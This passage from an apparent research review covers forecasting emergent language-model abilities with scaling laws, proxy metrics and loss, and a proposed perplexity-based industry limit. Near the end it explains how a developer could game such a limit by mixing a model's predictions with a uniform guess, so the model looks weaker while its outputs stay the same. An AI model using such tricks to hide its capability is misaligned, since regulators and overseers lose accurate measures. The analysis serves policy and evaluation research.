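These are real forecasts of where a flat curve will turn upward, which Wei and colleagues had said nobody could make by extrapolating the scores. However, 0.1 nats is a fairly generous tolerance, because an error of that size could mean a large error in model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 and APPS, a hard programming test, they predicted that the ability would emerge 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they estimated to mean a model with about 325 billion parameters,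 with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Most of their errors on the four main tasks were smaller than 0.1 nats, but they compared several formulas on those same tasks, so the test was not entirely blind. They made the APPS forecast without knowing the answer, but checking it would require a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the emergence point. It might speed up a change inside the model or reveal an ability the model already has. For MMLU, work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests that much of the effect comes from learning the question format. Either way, a model that seems to lack an ability when prompted may show it after finetuning on only a few hundred examples, which matters to anyone assessing whether a model is dangerous.

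### Why wrong answers make accuracy hard to forecast

Multiple-choice scores have been particularly hard to predict, and Schaeffer, who had led the 2023 work on metrics, returned to the problem a year later. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities become a score:

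$$\log p(\text{right}) \;\rightarrow\; p(\text{right}) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_j p(\text{option } j)} \;\rightarrow\; \text{accuracy}.$$

The first two quantities depend only on the right answer. The third compares the right answer with the other options, and accuracy records only whether the right answer came first. The researchers used five model families and 12 benchmarks, and measured how strongly each quantity correlated with training compute on each question. On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the comparison with the other options, that share fell to about 40%, and the correlations for accuracy were weaker still.

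In this example, three models of increasing size are given a question with two options, "What is the capital of Australia: Canberra or Sydney?" The numbers are invented, and the probabilities don't add up to 1 because each model also gives some probability to other text.

| Model | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Loss on the right answer (nats) | Canberra's share of the two | Result |
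|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 3.91 | 67% | Right |
| Medium | 6% | 9% | 2.81 | 40% | Wrong |
| Large | 60% | 10% | 0.51 | 86% | Right |

The medium model has learned that the answer is an Australian city, which makes both options more probable. The probability of the right answer triples, but the more famous city becomes more probable still, so the model gets the question wrong. On a test made up of such questions, accuracy would fall from 100% to zero and then return to 100%, while the loss on the right answer improved throughout. Extrapolating only that loss would not predict the fall in accuracy.

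Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Changes in the probabilities of wrong options may not cancel out, because accuracy depends on whether any one of them becomes more probable than the right answer. The Brier score doesn't solve it either, since it also includes the wrong options. Schaeffer's group had used that score in the 2023 paper to make jumps disappear, but the later result shows that a metric can be smooth and still be hard to predict.

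A better forecast would predict the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. Schaeffer and colleagues found some hope for this, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends accurately.

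### Following an expert's solution

Forecasting is easier if a developer only wants to know which of two options will turn out better. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text datasets. They measured how often small models' results correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model on ten tasks. Guessing would get half of the 300 possible pairs right.

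MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, took much less compute to predict than HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Some tasks were difficult to predict at every model size. According to Patel and colleagues' summary of the results, measures based on the likelihood of the answers could predict the ranking with 0.01% of the compute used for the larger models. Models that small often score at chance on the tasks, so their accuracy is of little use for comparing them, but the probabilities they give to correct answers already differ.

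Patel's group took this further in 2026. The researchers give a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each successive token. The model doesn't have to solve the problem or write anything. From ten measures of its predictions and eight ways of weighting the tokens, they built 80 proxy metrics of the form

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

In one of these, $m_t$ is 1 if the expert's token $t$ is among the model's five most probable and 0 otherwise, and $w_t$ is how common that token is. A model that can't finish a proof may still rank many of the expert's tokens in its top five, so this number can rise long before the model solves anything.

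On the DataDecide models, that metric ranked more than 85% of the pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. Matching that accuracy with the small models' test scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. This comparison somewhat favors the metric, because the researchers picked it as the best of 80 after seeing the results.

Their forecasts of actual accuracy are a fairer test, since they chose the metric using early checkpoints only. They followed a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI up to update 80,000 and predicted its scores on ten benchmarks at update 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Forecasts from the proxy metrics had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from compute. On MMLU, the error was 0.1 points. But the proxy metrics gave the best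 forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and all the results come from one training run. The study doesn't show that the same curves would predict a larger model's scores from those of smaller ones, or that they would work for accuracy on the hardest reasoning tests.

### How often the curves hold

Successful forecasts may give a misleading picture if researchers mostly publish the tasks that worked. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, therefore went back to an earlier study with 46 tasks and looked at all of them. A well-behaved task follows a curve such as

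$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score and $x$ is the loss on a chosen text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in such a smooth and predictable way. On the others, performance fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On one question-answering task, models trained on one body of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found quite different trends on three. Performance on common-sense questions went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, perhaps because the studies used different numbers of answer options.

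The 39% figure depends on the 46 tasks and the range of models, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. A narrow range of models can hide a trend. On one yes-or-no reading test, a trend invisible in one study became clearer in the other, whose models covered a wider range of losses. The paper says that better techniques might overcome some of the difficulties.

Later work is more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple report that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than first predicting the loss and then converting that to accuracy, because errors in the two steps add up. The models had up to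 17 billion parameters. This shows that direct forecasts can work on tasks where accuracy improves steadily, but the tasks people worry about are often those on which small models show no progress.

Lourie returned to the subject in October 2026 with a different group, arguing in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) that small models have seemed unreliable largely because researchers tune them badly. Small models are more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In the smallest models, with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings gave a nearly optimal loss, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. The researchers could not recover a scaling law when they tried only four or 16 settings at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256.

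Poor tuning of small models could also create a false impression of emergence by making them look unnecessarily weak next to larger ones. However, the study only partly answers the 2025 criticism because its scaling laws predict loss rather than abilities. To get from loss to abilities, it assumes that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity. It also warns that small errors build up when researchers extrapolate.

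### A limit based on perplexity

The link between loss and abilities became a policy question in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as a shared metric (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Because perplexity falls as loss falls, such a limit would in effect set a minimum loss for every company's models.

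A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made the wider case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system in which companies need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and people become more capable.

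The forecasting research offers arguments both for and against a regulatory limit based on perplexity. One argument for it is that developers can still predict loss, which determines perplexity, further ahead than any other quantity. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with a ten-thousandth of its compute, while Snell's group could forecast abilities that had not yet appeared only from models with about a half to a quarter of the compute. A company could estimate before an expensive run whether the model would cross the limit. Regulators also wouldn't need to guess in advance which dangerous abilities to test for.

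However, perplexity can miss important abilities. Patel's group compared reasoning models that had different kinds of additional training, as models under a shared limit would, and found that web-text loss predicted their ranking poorly. The choice of text would also be contentious, because Lourie's 2025 study shows that it can change which models seem to be ahead. And a model below the limit could still gain an ability from a little finetuning.

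A company could also game the measure, for example by averaging each of a model's predictions with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. This would roughly halve the probability of the true token, so perplexity would nearly double and the model would look much weaker. But the most probable token would stay the same at every step, so any answer produced by always choosing that token would not change. Inspectors could probably detect such a simple trick, but only if they had access to the model.

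Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers instead of for predicting text, is a harder problem for the proposal because it can legitimately improve a model without lowering its perplexity on ordinary text. Companies would also have a stronger reason to invest in reinforcement learning if they could no longer lower their models' perplexity.
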